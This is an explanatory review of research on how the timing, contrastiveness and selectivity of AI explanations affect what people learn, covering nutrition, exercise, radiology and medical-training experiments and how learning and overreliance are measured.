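# How the timing, number of outcomes and selectivity of AI explanations affect what people learn

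## The three design choices and how learning is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help people with a growing range of decisions, from choosing a drug for a patient to planning a meal. They usually give a recommendation and often an explanation of the reasons for it. Explainable AI, the field that studies these explanations, developed largely around trust. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) describes the field's running hypothesis that people will understand a more transparent system better and therefore trust it. A smaller, newer body of research examines what people can do afterwards without the system, out of concern that they may lose skills. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which people had used software for managing fixed assets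 for years, and the decline in their accounting skills became apparent only after the software went out of use.

Three choices in designing an explanation for AI advice may each affect what people learn: when the explanation appears relative to the AI's answer, how many possible decisions it covers, and how much of the reasoning it includes.

### One decision, explained in different ways

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked about a thousand volunteers and paid online workers which of two meals contained more of some nutrient, such as fat. Suppose meal A is buttered toast with avocado and a boiled egg, and meal B is rice with black beans and grated cheese. The table starts with the most common arrangement in decision support, where everything is on the screen at once, and then changes one choice at a time. The meals and wordings are illustrative.

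| Choice that changes | Design | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | Concurrent design with a one-sided explanation | "Meal A contains more fat. Avocado is a significant source of fat, the egg yolk adds some, and so does the butter." |
| Timing | Decide-first design | The two meals alone. After the person has chosen, the same recommendation and explanation, with a chance to revise |
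| Timing | Explanation-only design | "Avocado is a significant source of fat, the egg yolk adds some, and so does the butter." No recommendation |
| Number of decisions | Contrastive explanation | "Meal A contains more fat than meal B. A has avocado, a significant source of fat, where B has beans, which contain almost none." |
| Number of decisions | Evidence for both decisions | "For meal A: the avocado, the egg yolk and the butter. For meal B: the cheese." |
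| Amount of reasoning | Selective explanation | "Meal A contains more fat. Avocado is a significant source of fat." |

In a concurrent design, the AI's recommendation and explanation appear with the task, before the person has decided. In a decide-first design, the person commits to an answer, then sees the recommendation and explanation and may revise. Gajos and Mamykina call this the "Update" design, and others call it "two-step". An explanation-only design leaves out the recommendation, so the person has to use the facts in the explanation to work out which meal to choose.

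A one-sided explanation, which Buçinca and colleagues call "unilateral", supports only the recommended decision. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons why the recommended decision (the fact, here meal A) is better than a named alternative (the foil, here meal B). A selective explanation shows or emphasises only part of the available reasoning, chosen by a stated rule. In the table, the rule is to keep the largest source of fat and drop the rest.

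The choices overlap more in practice than they appear to in the table. A contrastive explanation leaves out whatever the two options have in common, so it is usually selective as well. Buçinca and colleagues tested contrastive explanations that covered only the differences between two options, and one-sided explanations that covered every consideration in favour of the recommendation. The two types therefore differ in both the number of decisions they explain and the amount of reasoning they include.

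Labels can also mislead when there are only two options. Gajos and Mamykina class "Avocados are a significant source of fat" as a contrastive explanation because, with two meals, the foil is obvious and needs no mention. By the definitions used here, the same sentence printed beside a recommendation would count as one-sided and selective. The distinction is clearer with more options. In Buçinca and colleagues' task, people chose the best of seven forms of exercise for a fictional person, so a contrast had to pick out one of the other six.

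### Explanations between people

Two of the three choices, the number of decisions and the amount of reasoning, come from research on how people explain things to one another. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and argued that designers of explainable AI had mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. Two of his main findings were that human explanations are contrastive and selective.

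People who ask why something happened generally want to know why it happened instead of something else, even if they do not say what. The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the fact and the alternative the foil, and held that to explain one rather than the other we must cite a causal difference between them. Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "Because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door closed. It fails if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well. Miller applies the same idea to an imaginary program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. To explain why a picture counts as a spider instead of a beetle, it is enough to mention eight legs instead of six. Without a foil, the explanation would also have to cover the eyes, wings and stinger.

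People select which causes to mention partly by the difference between fact and foil. They also favour abnormal causes over normal ones. For example, faulty seals are a better explanation of the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger than the oxygen in the atmosphere, although the explosion needed both. People also favour intentional actions over accidents.

Not everyone accepts the strong claim that all explanation is contrastive. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber reject it for plain questions of fact, which people tend to ask out of curiosity rather than surprise. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher Ruben, who also doubts the claim and thinks traditional theories of explanation could accommodate contrasts anyway. For designers, the more serious limitation is that Miller's review concerns the explanations people give, seek and prefer. Although he calls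 learning the primary function of explanation, it does not follow that an AI system that imitates human explanation will teach its users anything. Buçinca and colleagues later found in an experiment that contrastive explanations can teach more than one-sided ones.

### Four things a study may measure

Researchers who report that an explanation "helped" may have measured any of several outcomes.

Task learning is improvement in a person's own decisions once the AI's help is gone. It is the outcome of most interest here.

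Learning about the AI means learning when it tends to be right or wrong. Someone might notice that a system is often wrong about soups and still not know how much fat a soup contains. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) suggested studying this kind of learning by asking people to predict the AI's answers and interviewing them afterwards.

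Reliance is what people do with the recommendation. Overreliance means following it when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. They distinguish reliance, a behaviour, from trust, an attitude, since a person may have to use a system they distrust. They also warn against treating agreement as reliance, because somebody who would have picked meal A anyway agrees with the AI without depending on it. A decide-first design lets researchers see whether the person changed their answer, and 20 of the 22 experiments used a multi-step procedure of this sort.

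Felt understanding is what people say about their own grasp of the task or the system, usually on a questionnaire.

Many studies also report immediate benefit, the improvement in decisions while the AI's help is on the screen, which is easily mistaken for learning. In the exercise task of Buçinca and colleagues, unaided people in preliminary trials picked the best option about 30% of the time, and the researchers set their simulated AI to be right in 10 of 14 tasks (71.4%). A participant who copied every recommendation without reading the explanations would more than double her accuracy, to 71.4%, with no underreliance and total overreliance. Without the AI, her accuracy should return to about 30%. Real participants are less extreme, but Gajos and Mamykina found designs that gave an immediate benefit and no detectable learning.

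A study can show that people learned without showing that they relied less on wrong advice. Gajos and Mamykina's simulated AI, the "Meal Assistant", was always right. That suited a study of whether people take in correct information, but it meant the experiment could not measure overreliance or whether people learn to spot the AI's mistakes. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, participants learned more from one kind of contrastive explanation than from one-sided ones, but they followed wrong recommendations about as often.

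Felt understanding is a poor substitute for the other measures. Among people who had AI support in that 2025 experiment, felt competence did not correlate with actual learning. A separate rating of how connected people felt to the AI, which included questions about trust, correlated with both accuracy (0.26) and overreliance (0.22). We would expect roughly this pattern if people who felt more connected to the AI followed it more, whether or not it was right. Miller gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Explanations can persuade as well as inform, and a designer who wants trust may prefer a convincing explanation to the true cause of a decision.

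The content of an explanation also limits what people can learn from it. Miller distinguishes an explanation of how a system reached a decision from a justification, which gives reasons why the decision is good. The sentence about avocados is a justification, and a reader can apply it to the next meal. An account of which pixels most affected the program's output might help someone judge the program, but it seems unlikely to help them judge a meal. This reference uses "explanation" for both, as most researchers in this area do.

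### Testing people before and after

Researchers detect task learning by having people decide alone (the pre-test), then with the AI (the assisted block), then alone again (the post-test). Buçinca and colleagues used blocks of 5, 14 and 5 tasks. Each participant saw only one design, and one group worked without AI throughout.

Gajos and Mamykina mixed the three stages together. They chose eight nutrition concepts for each participant, such as the fact that avocados are a significant source of fat, and asked three different questions about each concept. The first question served as the pre-test, the second came with whatever help the design offered, and the third served as the post-test. They shuffled all 24 questions, so a question that was a pre-test for one participant could be a post-test for another. This kept an unusually easy question from being mistaken for learning. Every participant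 also tried every design in the experiment, with different concepts for each design.

A rise in scores from pre-test to post-test is not enough to show that an AI design taught people, because they may also improve through practice or outcome feedback (being told after a decision whether it was correct). Gajos and Mamykina therefore included two conditions with no AI. In one, people received only outcome feedback ("Correct" or "Not quite"), which earlier work had found to teach no more than giving no feedback. Scores still rose a little in this condition, so an AI design must produce a larger rise to be credited with teaching. In the other, people answered first, then received outcome feedback and the same explanation the AI would have given, an approach that earlier work had found effective for learning. If people learn in this condition but not with an AI design, the test and the facts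 being taught are unlikely to be the reason.

Both teams tested people in the same session, which lasted a median of six minutes in the nutrition study, so neither result shows how much anyone remembered a week later. Averages can also hide differences between people, so both teams recorded need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

### Putting a number on learning

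Suppose one person goes from 50% to 60% correct and another from 80% to 90%. Both gained ten points, but the second person had much less room to improve. Gajos and Mamykina allow for this with a measure from physics teaching. Marx and Cummings (2007), in *Normalized change*, proposed dividing a gain by the largest gain that was possible, and a loss by the largest loss that was possible. With scores written as proportions between 0 and 1, the normalised change *c* is:

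*c* = (post − pre) / (1 − pre), if the score rises

*c* = (post − pre) / pre, if the score falls

*c* = 0, if the score stays the same

A person who goes from 0.50 to 0.75 has gained 0.25 out of a possible 0.50, so *c* = 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.50. A person who drops from 0.50 to 0.25 has lost 0.25 out of a possible 0.50, so *c* = −0.50. In the example above, *c* is 0.20 for the move from 50% to 60% and 0.50 for the move from 80% to 90%. Gajos and Mamykina compute immediate benefit in the same way, but use the score from the assisted questions instead of the post-test score.

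The separate rule for losses fixes a flaw in an older measure, Hake's normalised gain, which divides by 1 − pre in every case. If someone falls from 0.90 to 0.45, the older formula gives −0.45 / 0.10 = −4.5. If nine others in the group each closed half the distance to a perfect score, the average of the individual gains is exactly zero. Normalised change gives the same person −0.45 / 0.90 = −0.50 and the group an average of 0.40. The older formula also fails for anyone who falls from a perfect score, because it divides by zero, as *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) also notes.

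Normalised change has weaknesses too. It still depends on where people start, as *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) points out, so two groups can improve by the same number of questions and get different values. Guessing can also affect it. According to PhysPort's *Normalized gain*, a guide for physics teachers, researchers who found that losses were fairly common could not tell whether students had lost knowledge or had guessed right the first time and wrong the second. This is a serious concern when people choose between two meals, because a guesser is right half the time. Spreading eight concepts over three conditions also leaves fewer than three per condition for each person. Individual values therefore mean very little, and only averages over a couple of hundred people are worth interpreting.

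Buçinca and colleagues instead used analysis of covariance, comparing post-test scores after adjusting them for pre-test scores. The method estimates from all participants how strongly the pre-test score predicts the post-test score, then calculates what each group would have scored on the post-test if the groups had started level. Suppose people with design X average 0.30 on the pre-test and 0.45 on the post-test, people with design Y average 0.40 and 0.47, and each extra 0.10 on the pre-test goes with an extra 0.05 on the post-test. Y's unadjusted post-test score is slightly higher, but at a common pre-test score of 0.35, X's expected post-test score is higher, at 0.475 compared with 0.445 for Y. The method avoids dividing by a small number, but in this simple form it assumes that the link between the two scores is a straight line with the same slope in every group.

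The two measures are on different scales. An adjusted post-test score of 0.40 means people got 40% of the final questions right, which could be lower than their starting score. A normalised change of 0.40 means their score rose by 40% of the gap between their starting score and a perfect one. Readers can compare designs within either study, but they cannot compare the learning figures from the nutrition experiments with those from the exercise experiment.

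## Explanations shown with, after or instead of the AI's answer

Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested the concurrent, decide-first and explanation-only designs in three separate experiments that used the same kind of meal questions, the same simulated AI and the same scoring. All three designs helped people choose better while the help was on the screen, but only the explanation-only design led to detectable task learning.

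### The nutrition experiments

Each participant got three questions on each of eight concepts, which covered carbohydrates, fat, protein and fibre. The researchers randomly assigned the concepts to the AI design and the two baselines without AI. Participants found out whether they were right on every pre-test question, but not on the questions the AI helped with, because people who use AI for real decisions often do not know the right answer at the time.

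The Meal Assistant was always right, although the instructions described it as right "most of the time but not always". Participants therefore had a reason to check its advice, but anyone who simply believed it would have picked up only true information.

In the first experiment, 251 people used the concurrent design. Their average immediate benefit was 0.341, compared with 0.167 when they had only correctness feedback. This advantage almost disappeared on the later unaided questions, where average learning was 0.206 with the AI and 0.189 with correctness feedback only, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People learned significantly more (0.325) when correctness feedback came with the same explanation.

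In the second experiment, 268 people used the decide-first design. Gajos and Mamykina expected people to learn from it, partly because it had reduced overreliance in earlier research. People's first answers were no better than those in the baseline conditions, but the answers they revised after seeing the advice were significantly better, and the immediate benefit was 0.391. However, average learning was only 0.121, slightly below the 0.157 for correctness feedback only, and that difference was not significant either.

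In the third experiment, 221 people used the explanation-only design. The immediate benefit was 0.422. Learning averaged 0.342, which was higher than with correctness feedback alone (0.138) and about the same as with correctness feedback and an explanation (0.320).

| AI design in the experiment | Measure | With the AI design | Correctness feedback only | Correctness feedback and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
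| Concurrent (n = 251) | Immediate benefit | 0.341 | 0.167 | 0.158 |
| | Learning | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Decide-first (n = 268) | Immediate benefit | 0.391 | 0.110 | 0.178 |
| | Learning | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation-only (n = 221) | Immediate benefit | 0.422 | 0.158 | 0.144 |
| | Learning | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All figures are average normalised changes from the pre-test.

Gajos and Mamykina then repeated the third experiment with new participants, all of them unpaid volunteers. Every difference that was significant the first time was significant again, with effects of similar size. It is unclear how many people took part, because the paper gives the number as 300 in its introduction and 270 in its results. Its breakdown of participants by gender adds up to 300.

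The average immediate benefit was well below 1 even when the AI gave a recommendation, although the AI was always right. This is partly because of how normalised change works. Someone who answered every question correctly in both the pre-test and the assisted stage gets a score of zero, because nothing changed. This probably happened often, since each condition had only two or three concepts. The low averages therefore do not show that people ignored most of the advice.

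Leaving out the recommendation did not noticeably reduce the immediate benefit, but this may depend on how simple the task was. Someone who knows that avocados are high in fat and sees avocado in only one of the two meals has little left to work out. Gajos and Mamykina cite evidence that explanations alone may help less with the immediate task when they are not contrastive. They also point out that with many options, such as medical treatments, the system would first have to predict which ones the person was considering.

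### Why timing alone cannot explain the results

People learned from explanations shown before the decision in the explanation-only design, but the researchers detected no learning in the concurrent design. When explanations came after the decision, people learned from those given with correctness feedback, in all three experiments, but not from those given as AI advice in the decide-first design. Timing alone therefore does not explain the differences in learning.

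Participants who got only correctness feedback also learned little, even though they always found out the right answer, because with two meals "Not quite" meant that the other one was correct. Those in the explanation-only design learned without any feedback on the assisted question, so knowing the right answer was neither enough for learning nor necessary. People seem to have learned from the sentence about avocados when it came with a confirmed answer or with no answer, but not when it came with a recommendation that might have been wrong.

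The most informative comparison is within the second experiment, where the same people used the decide-first design for some concepts and got correctness feedback with an explanation for others. In both conditions they gave an answer, then saw the correct one and a reason for it. Yet average learning was 0.121 with the decide-first design and 0.354 with the feedback. Gajos and Mamykina had not expected this difference and suggest several possible reasons.

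One possible reason is that people pay more attention to information from human experts than to the same information from an AI. The third experiment is evidence against this being the main reason, because the explanations in it also came from the AI, and people learned about as much from them as from explanations given as feedback.

Another possibility is that people read feedback on their own answer carefully but treat advice as optional. This fits all three experiments reasonably well. In the explanation-only design, people who wanted help had to read the explanation because no other help was available.

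It is also possible that people in the decide-first design only considered whether to accept or reject the recommendation, without combining the explanation with what they already knew. Someone whose first answer matched the recommendation would have had especially little reason to read further. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that this design may reduce overreliance by making people think harder about their own knowledge but not about the AI's information. If so, the design could reduce overreliance without increasing learning.

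### Having to work out the answer

Gajos and Mamykina favor the view that people learn when they have to work out the decision themselves. They draw on the idea of cognitive engagement, education researchers' term for the effort learners put into understanding something. People can act on an AI's answer without thinking much about the reasons for it, but if the AI gives only the reasons, they must connect them to the meals before they can use them.

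The account relies on the ICAP framework, a theory of learning that Chi and Wylie set out in 2014. ICAP stands for interactive, constructive, active and passive. A student who listens to a lecture is passive, and one who underlines the important parts of a text is active. A constructive student produces something that was not in the material, such as an explanation in her own words, and an interactive student does this with someone else. The theory predicts that students learn more at each step from passive to interactive. Gajos and Mamykina regard the explanation-only design as constructive because the person has to infer which decision the explanation supports. They suspect that the decide-first design was not fully constructive.

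In 2018, Dey, Karahalios and Fu compared two navigation aids that both showed people their location on a map. One also had arrows showing when and where to turn. People found their way equally well with both, but those without the arrows learned significantly more about the area. Gajos and Mamykina designed their third experiment with this result in mind.

Cognitive engagement is a plausible cause of the learning, but the experiments do not test this directly. Gajos and Mamykina inferred engagement from how much people learned, because they considered the existing questionnaires unsuitable for brief tasks in which learning is a by-product.

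A simpler explanation is that many people do not read the reasons when the answer is next to them. To learn that avocados are high in fat, they only need to read and remember one sentence. The baseline with feedback and an explanation gives this idea some support. People in that baseline learned as much as people in the explanation-only design, even though they already had the correct answer when they saw the explanation and had nothing left to work out. Defenders of the engagement account could reply that finding out you were wrong makes you think about why. That may well be true, but it is a different mechanism from having to reach the decision yourself.

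If reading the explanation is enough for people to learn, designers could keep the recommendation and make the explanation harder to skip. If people need to work out the answer themselves, designers would have to withhold the recommendation, at least until people have tried. Researchers could test which is true by adding a condition in which people see a recommendation but must answer a question about the explanation before continuing.

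### How far the result can be trusted

No participant used more than one of the three AI designs, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to experiments. The case for the explanation-only design therefore depends on comparing each design with its own baselines. Subtracting the learning from correctness feedback alone leaves 0.017 for the concurrent design, −0.036 for the decide-first design and 0.204 for the explanation-only design. The last figure is much larger, but it comes from a different group of people. Volunteers made up 217 of the 251 participants in the first experiment and 36 of the 221 in the third, where most were paid workers.

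The difference in participants is less likely to have produced the result because the replication used only volunteers and led to the same conclusions. People in all three experiments also learned similar amounts from correctness feedback with an explanation (0.325, 0.354 and 0.320), which suggests that the groups were about equally able to learn from these explanations. A direct comparison would still be valuable, mainly to show how large the advantage is.

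The concurrent design may still teach people something, despite the lack of a significant difference. Gajos and Mamykina planned for enough participants to detect a difference of at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered small, but they could easily have missed a smaller one. Small amounts of learning might add up over thousands of decisions at work.

#### An AI that makes mistakes

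The Meal Assistant never made a mistake, so the first two experiments tested the concurrent and decide-first designs under favourable conditions, but people still did not detectably learn. The lack of mistakes also means we don't know how false explanations would affect people in the explanation-only design. If people think harder about an explanation when no recommendation accompanies it, they may remember a false one better, or they may be more likely to notice that it is false.

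In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to classify buildings by architectural style. They compared no AI support, AI advice alone, advice with correct explanations and advice with incorrect explanations. When correct advice came with incorrect explanations, people later performed worse on their own and reasoned less well about the task. They also made worse decisions while working with the AI.

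This is evidence against any strong version of the idea that a recommendation stops people from taking in the explanation, because the false explanations would have done no harm if people had ignored them. It also shows that a bad explanation can do harm even when the recommendation is correct. Perhaps people read explanations more closely when they know very little about the subject, or when the task lets them apply the same reasoning repeatedly.

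#### What the screen emphasised

Green arrows pointed to the explanation in the explanation-only design, but to the recommended answer in the other two AI designs. People may have learned more from the explanation-only design partly because the arrows drew their attention to the explanation.

Gajos and Mamykina think this effect was very small, because people learned reliably from the explanations that came with correctness feedback, even though those explanations had no such emphasis. That shows people can learn without the arrows, but it doesn't rule out that the arrows made a difference when an explanation appeared before the decision. They could easily have kept the emphasis the same across designs.

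#### Who learned, and for how long

In the third experiment and its replication, the researchers measured participants' need for cognition (how much they enjoy effortful thinking) and split them into higher- and lower-scoring groups. In the explanation-only design, the 207 higher scorers learned significantly more than the 229 lower scorers (0.388 compared with 0.255). The groups' learning did not differ significantly in either baseline condition. People who enjoy effortful thinking therefore seem to benefit more from this design, as we would expect if it works by making people think. The lower scorers still improved, but a company that adopted the design for all its staff might widen the gap between them.

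The experiments measured only immediate learning, the participants had no special expertise, and nothing important depended on their answers. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that experts making consequential decisions might engage more deeply with an AI than these participants did, in which case the concurrent design could work better for them. Deeper engagement may also take more time and effort, so a doctor with many patients waiting may reasonably prefer to be told the answer.

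### Explanations with outcome feedback

In the nutrition experiments, people learned reliably from an explanation when it came with outcome feedback. Most research on AI-assisted decisions omits this feedback. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) examined whether this omission could help explain why people and AI often work together less well than researchers had hoped.

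Their data came from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which covered 74 studies and 370 effect sizes. It measured human-AI synergy, meaning how well a person and an AI perform together compared with whichever performs better alone. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, an AI 80%, and the two together 76%. The AI has helped the person, but the synergy is negative because the AI would have done better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that synergy was negative on average and that AI explanations did not change this.

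In December 2025, Berger and colleagues reported a new analysis of the same studies, accounting for outcome feedback. They measured synergy with Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations. Where people received explanations but no feedback, synergy was negative, at −0.31 (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). Where they received both, it was 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero. The estimated difference was 0.60, with a 97% probability that synergy was higher with feedback. In studies without explanations, there was no evidence that feedback made a difference.

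Berger and colleagues think that feedback lets people check whether the AI's reasons are reliable. An explanation may direct someone's attention to useful features of a case, but she cannot find out whether relying on those features leads to the right answer unless she gets feedback. Feedback on many cases can teach her how good the AI is, how good she is herself, and which kinds of case each handles better.

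The evidence for this idea is weak. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback, and none randomly assigned people to receive it or not, so the studies with feedback may also have differed from the others in their tasks, participants or AI accuracy. Judging by Berger and colleagues' descriptions, only four of the ten appear to have combined feedback with explanations, so the estimate of 0.30 is based on very little research.

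Synergy measures performance while the AI is available, so a person could achieve positive synergy by learning when to trust the AI without getting better at the task. Only three of the ten studies with feedback reported how people's use of the AI changed from one case to the next. The nutrition experiments measured task learning but not learning about the AI. Still, in both sets of results, explanations were more useful when people could find out whether they had been right.

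An easy and more direct test of this would be to add outcome feedback to the concurrent design for a random half of the participants. Gajos and Mamykina gave no such feedback because they wanted to imitate decisions whose outcomes are unknown. Berger and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Lai and colleagues in which only 6 of 124 studies of human-AI decision making gave it. In Berger and colleagues' own data, the typical study lasted a single session, with a median of 30 cases and no practice, which leaves people little chance to learn. The usual experiments may therefore underestimate what people learn in jobs where they see how their decisions turn out, and are a better guide to jobs where people never find out.

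### Later tests of the explanation-only design

No independent team appears to have repeated the explanation-only experiment directly. The closest follow-up, by a team that included Gajos, is *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024). The team made explanation-only help one of four kinds of assistance that a system could choose between. A system designed to maximise learning improved it only some of the time, which the team attributed partly to a lack of techniques that reliably help people learn. Their view of explanation-only help is more cautious than the 2022 results alone would suggest.

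Later evidence, however, suggests that people can learn from a decide-first design. In the exercise experiment that Buçinca and colleagues published in 2025, people who received contrastive explanations after making their own choice gradually made better first choices, while people without AI did not improve significantly overall. The decide-first design may therefore have failed in the nutrition experiment partly because the explanations were short or the task was simple.

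#### Chat assistants and complete answers

More recent studies looked at people who can ask an AI assistant for help as they work. These studies do not separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of its explanation, but they are relevant to whether people need to do some of the thinking themselves.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI on reading-comprehension problems solved 76% of the final three problems after it was removed, compared with 89% for people who worked without AI throughout. The AI group also skipped more problems, so part of the difference may come from giving up sooner rather than from weaker skills. This result is worse than in the nutrition experiments, where people who used the concurrent design learned about as much as people who got only correctness feedback.

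Other studies suggest that how people use AI help affects what they learn. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles with a simulated AI, people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked performed worse after the researchers removed it. A statistical model linked skill development more closely to how much independent reasoning people kept doing than to how often they asked. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI help improved performance in a game but gave no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. Among 97 people, those who did better with the AI tended to do worse alone (correlation −0.307). Yet people who had used the AI rated their success in the unaided round higher than those who had not used it rated theirs.

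These patterns may not be effects of asking for help, because people who find a task difficult are more likely to ask and would probably have done worse on a later test anyway. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) offers somewhat better evidence because it changed the design of the assistant, giving some learners metacognitive feedback that helped them regulate their use of a language model. These learners asked for fewer complete answers and performed better on their own afterwards. Access to the assistant without this feedback did not detectably harm later performance, perhaps because fewer than 40% of people in that condition ever asked for a complete answer.

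#### Learning from recommendations in a hospital

A study of cancer diagnosis shows that people can learn a great deal from AI even when it gives them an answer. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at a large teaching hospital in China, in which 576 medical trainees learned to judge from CT scans whether lung nodules were cancerous. The experiments used a real AI, which classified 25 of the 30 test cases correctly. For each scan it outlined the nodule, estimated the probability of cancer and listed seven measurements, such as the nodule's volume and composition.

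In the second experiment, trainees attended a lecture and a short workshop and then diagnosed 30 cases. One group had the AI's help on the first 15 cases and worked alone on the rest, while another group never had AI. On the last 15 cases, the trainees who had used the AI were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for those who had not. This was close to a concurrent design as defined here, and it led to substantial task learning without outcome feedback. The trainees were assigned to groups at random, so differences in prior ability are unlikely to explain the result.

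While they had the AI's help, the trainees departed from its classification in 76% of the cases where it was wrong and 14% of those where it was right, so they were not simply copying it. A third group saw the AI's outlines and probabilities during the workshop, without the seven measurements, and had no AI help on any of the 30 cases. They were right 82.4% of the time on the last 15, so even fairly bare answers can teach people something.

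He and colleagues suggest that their medical trainees learned because the scan stayed visible, so they could compare it with the AI's judgement, and because the best performers won money. The first reason cannot explain why the nutrition experiments had different results, since the meals stayed visible there too. Motivation may partly explain the difference, because the trainees were practising a skill relevant to their profession, while the nutrition participants were mostly volunteers and paid workers doing a six-minute quiz.

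Repetition could matter just as much, since the trainees practised one skill on 15 assisted cases, whereas Gajos and Mamykina's participants got help with each nutrition concept only once. The hospital AI also gave a probability, leaving the trainees to make the final judgement and decide how confident to be. Any of these differences could have encouraged people to think about the case even though a recommendation was available.

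The hospital results show that people can sometimes learn from an explanation shown with a recommendation. But He and colleagues had no group that saw the outlined nodule and the seven measurements without the probability of cancer, so we do not know whether seeing the probability helped or hindered the trainees' learning.

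## How deciding first changes the use of AI advice

Most researchers who study the decide-first design want to reduce overreliance, and few test for learning. They reason that people who have already formed a view should be harder to mislead when the AI is wrong. Early results supported this, but results from recent experiments conflict, partly because researchers measure overreliance in different ways.

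### From a first judgement to a final answer

In a decide-first design, a radiologist might examine an X-ray alone and record her diagnosis before seeing any abnormalities flagged by an AI. The AI's answer may differ from hers. She spends some time on the advice, including any explanation, then keeps or revises her diagnosis.

Anchoring, the tendency of an early piece of information to pull later judgements towards it, can occur in both designs. In a concurrent design, the user sees the AI's answer from the start, and this anchor can influence what they look for in the image. In the decide-first design, the AI cannot affect the user's first judgement, but their own recorded answer can become an anchor when they decide whether to revise it. According to psychological research cited in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), people find it hard to reverse a decision because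 they have already put effort into it and tend to favour evidence that confirms it.

A radiologist who is more accurate than the AI should usually keep her own answer, so keeping one's answer isn't always a bias. Anchoring is a problem when people give their earlier answer more weight than it deserves, and we can't tell whether they do just from how often they revise.

### Cognitive forcing

Much of the interest in deciding first comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which tested "cognitive forcing", or arranging a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. In the three designs tested, people had to wait for a simulated AI's recommendation about nutrition, ask for it, or make their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance more than showing an explanation alongside the recommendation did.

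Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, point out that the 2021 paper reported its on-request design together with the other forcing designs, so it is hard to tell what that design achieved by itself. The same problem applies to deciding first, although later papers often cite the 2021 result as evidence for it.

Kokje and colleagues tested advice on request separately. They asked 80 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, with advice from a real face-recognition model that was right 92.5% of the time. When people could choose whether to see the advice, they asked for it on only 26.5% of the pairs. Overall, they were about as accurate as when the advice was always shown. They did slightly worse on pairs the AI had judged correctly, presumably because they often hadn't asked for the advice.

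Other early experiments that compared deciding first with seeing the AI's advice from the start found small effects or none. Fogliato and colleagues cite two, both with lay participants. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, making a prediction before seeing the AI's led to marginally better final predictions. A 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues detected no difference.

### Anchoring on the AI

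The radiology experiment in *Who Goes First?* provides the clearest evidence that concurrent advice anchors people. Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven used a concurrent design and eight used a decide-first design. The AI was a real system that their employer was considering using. It gave a confidence score for every finding and a red flag for any that scored 60% or more, but no explanation.

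The radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI on 91% of findings in the concurrent design and 89% in the decide-first design. The difference looks small because most findings were absent from most images, and the radiologists and the AI agreed on those. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists reported it 71% of the time in the concurrent design and 65% in the decide-first design.

The 60% threshold allowed a closer test, because findings that score 59% and 61% are almost equally likely according to the AI, but only the second gets a flag. In the concurrent design, radiologists reported 20% of the findings that scored just below the threshold and 48% of those at or just above it. In the decide-first design, the figures were 25% and 40%. The jump at the threshold, estimated with a statistical model, was 24 percentage points with concurrent advice and 11 with advice given afterwards.

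Radiologists who decided first rarely changed their decisions after seeing the flags, so their smaller jump at the threshold may partly reflect real differences between the findings on either side of it. The gap of about 13 points between the two groups is probably a better estimate of how much more the flags influenced radiologists who saw them from the start.

Anchoring was weaker for findings that were critical to the animal's health. Radiologists reported 76% of flagged non-critical findings with concurrent advice and 65% when they decided first. For critical findings, they reported 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs confirming, but it suggests that experts already judge independently when they think a mistake would be serious.

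### When the AI agrees

An explanation can only help people who read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed how long people spent on AI advice after making their own decision. Their 283 participants read data about students at a Portuguese university and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. The researchers simulated the AI in the first round of data collection and used a deliberately weakened real model in the second. The AI was correct about 73% of the time. Some participants saw only its prediction, while others also saw which facts about the student mattered most to that prediction, shown through highlighting, a bar chart or text.

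When the AI agreed with them, people took 54% as long to make their final decision as when it disagreed. The pattern was similar for every type of explanation. The analysis allowed for differences between students' cases, but people may also have taken longer over disagreements because they were already less sure of those answers.

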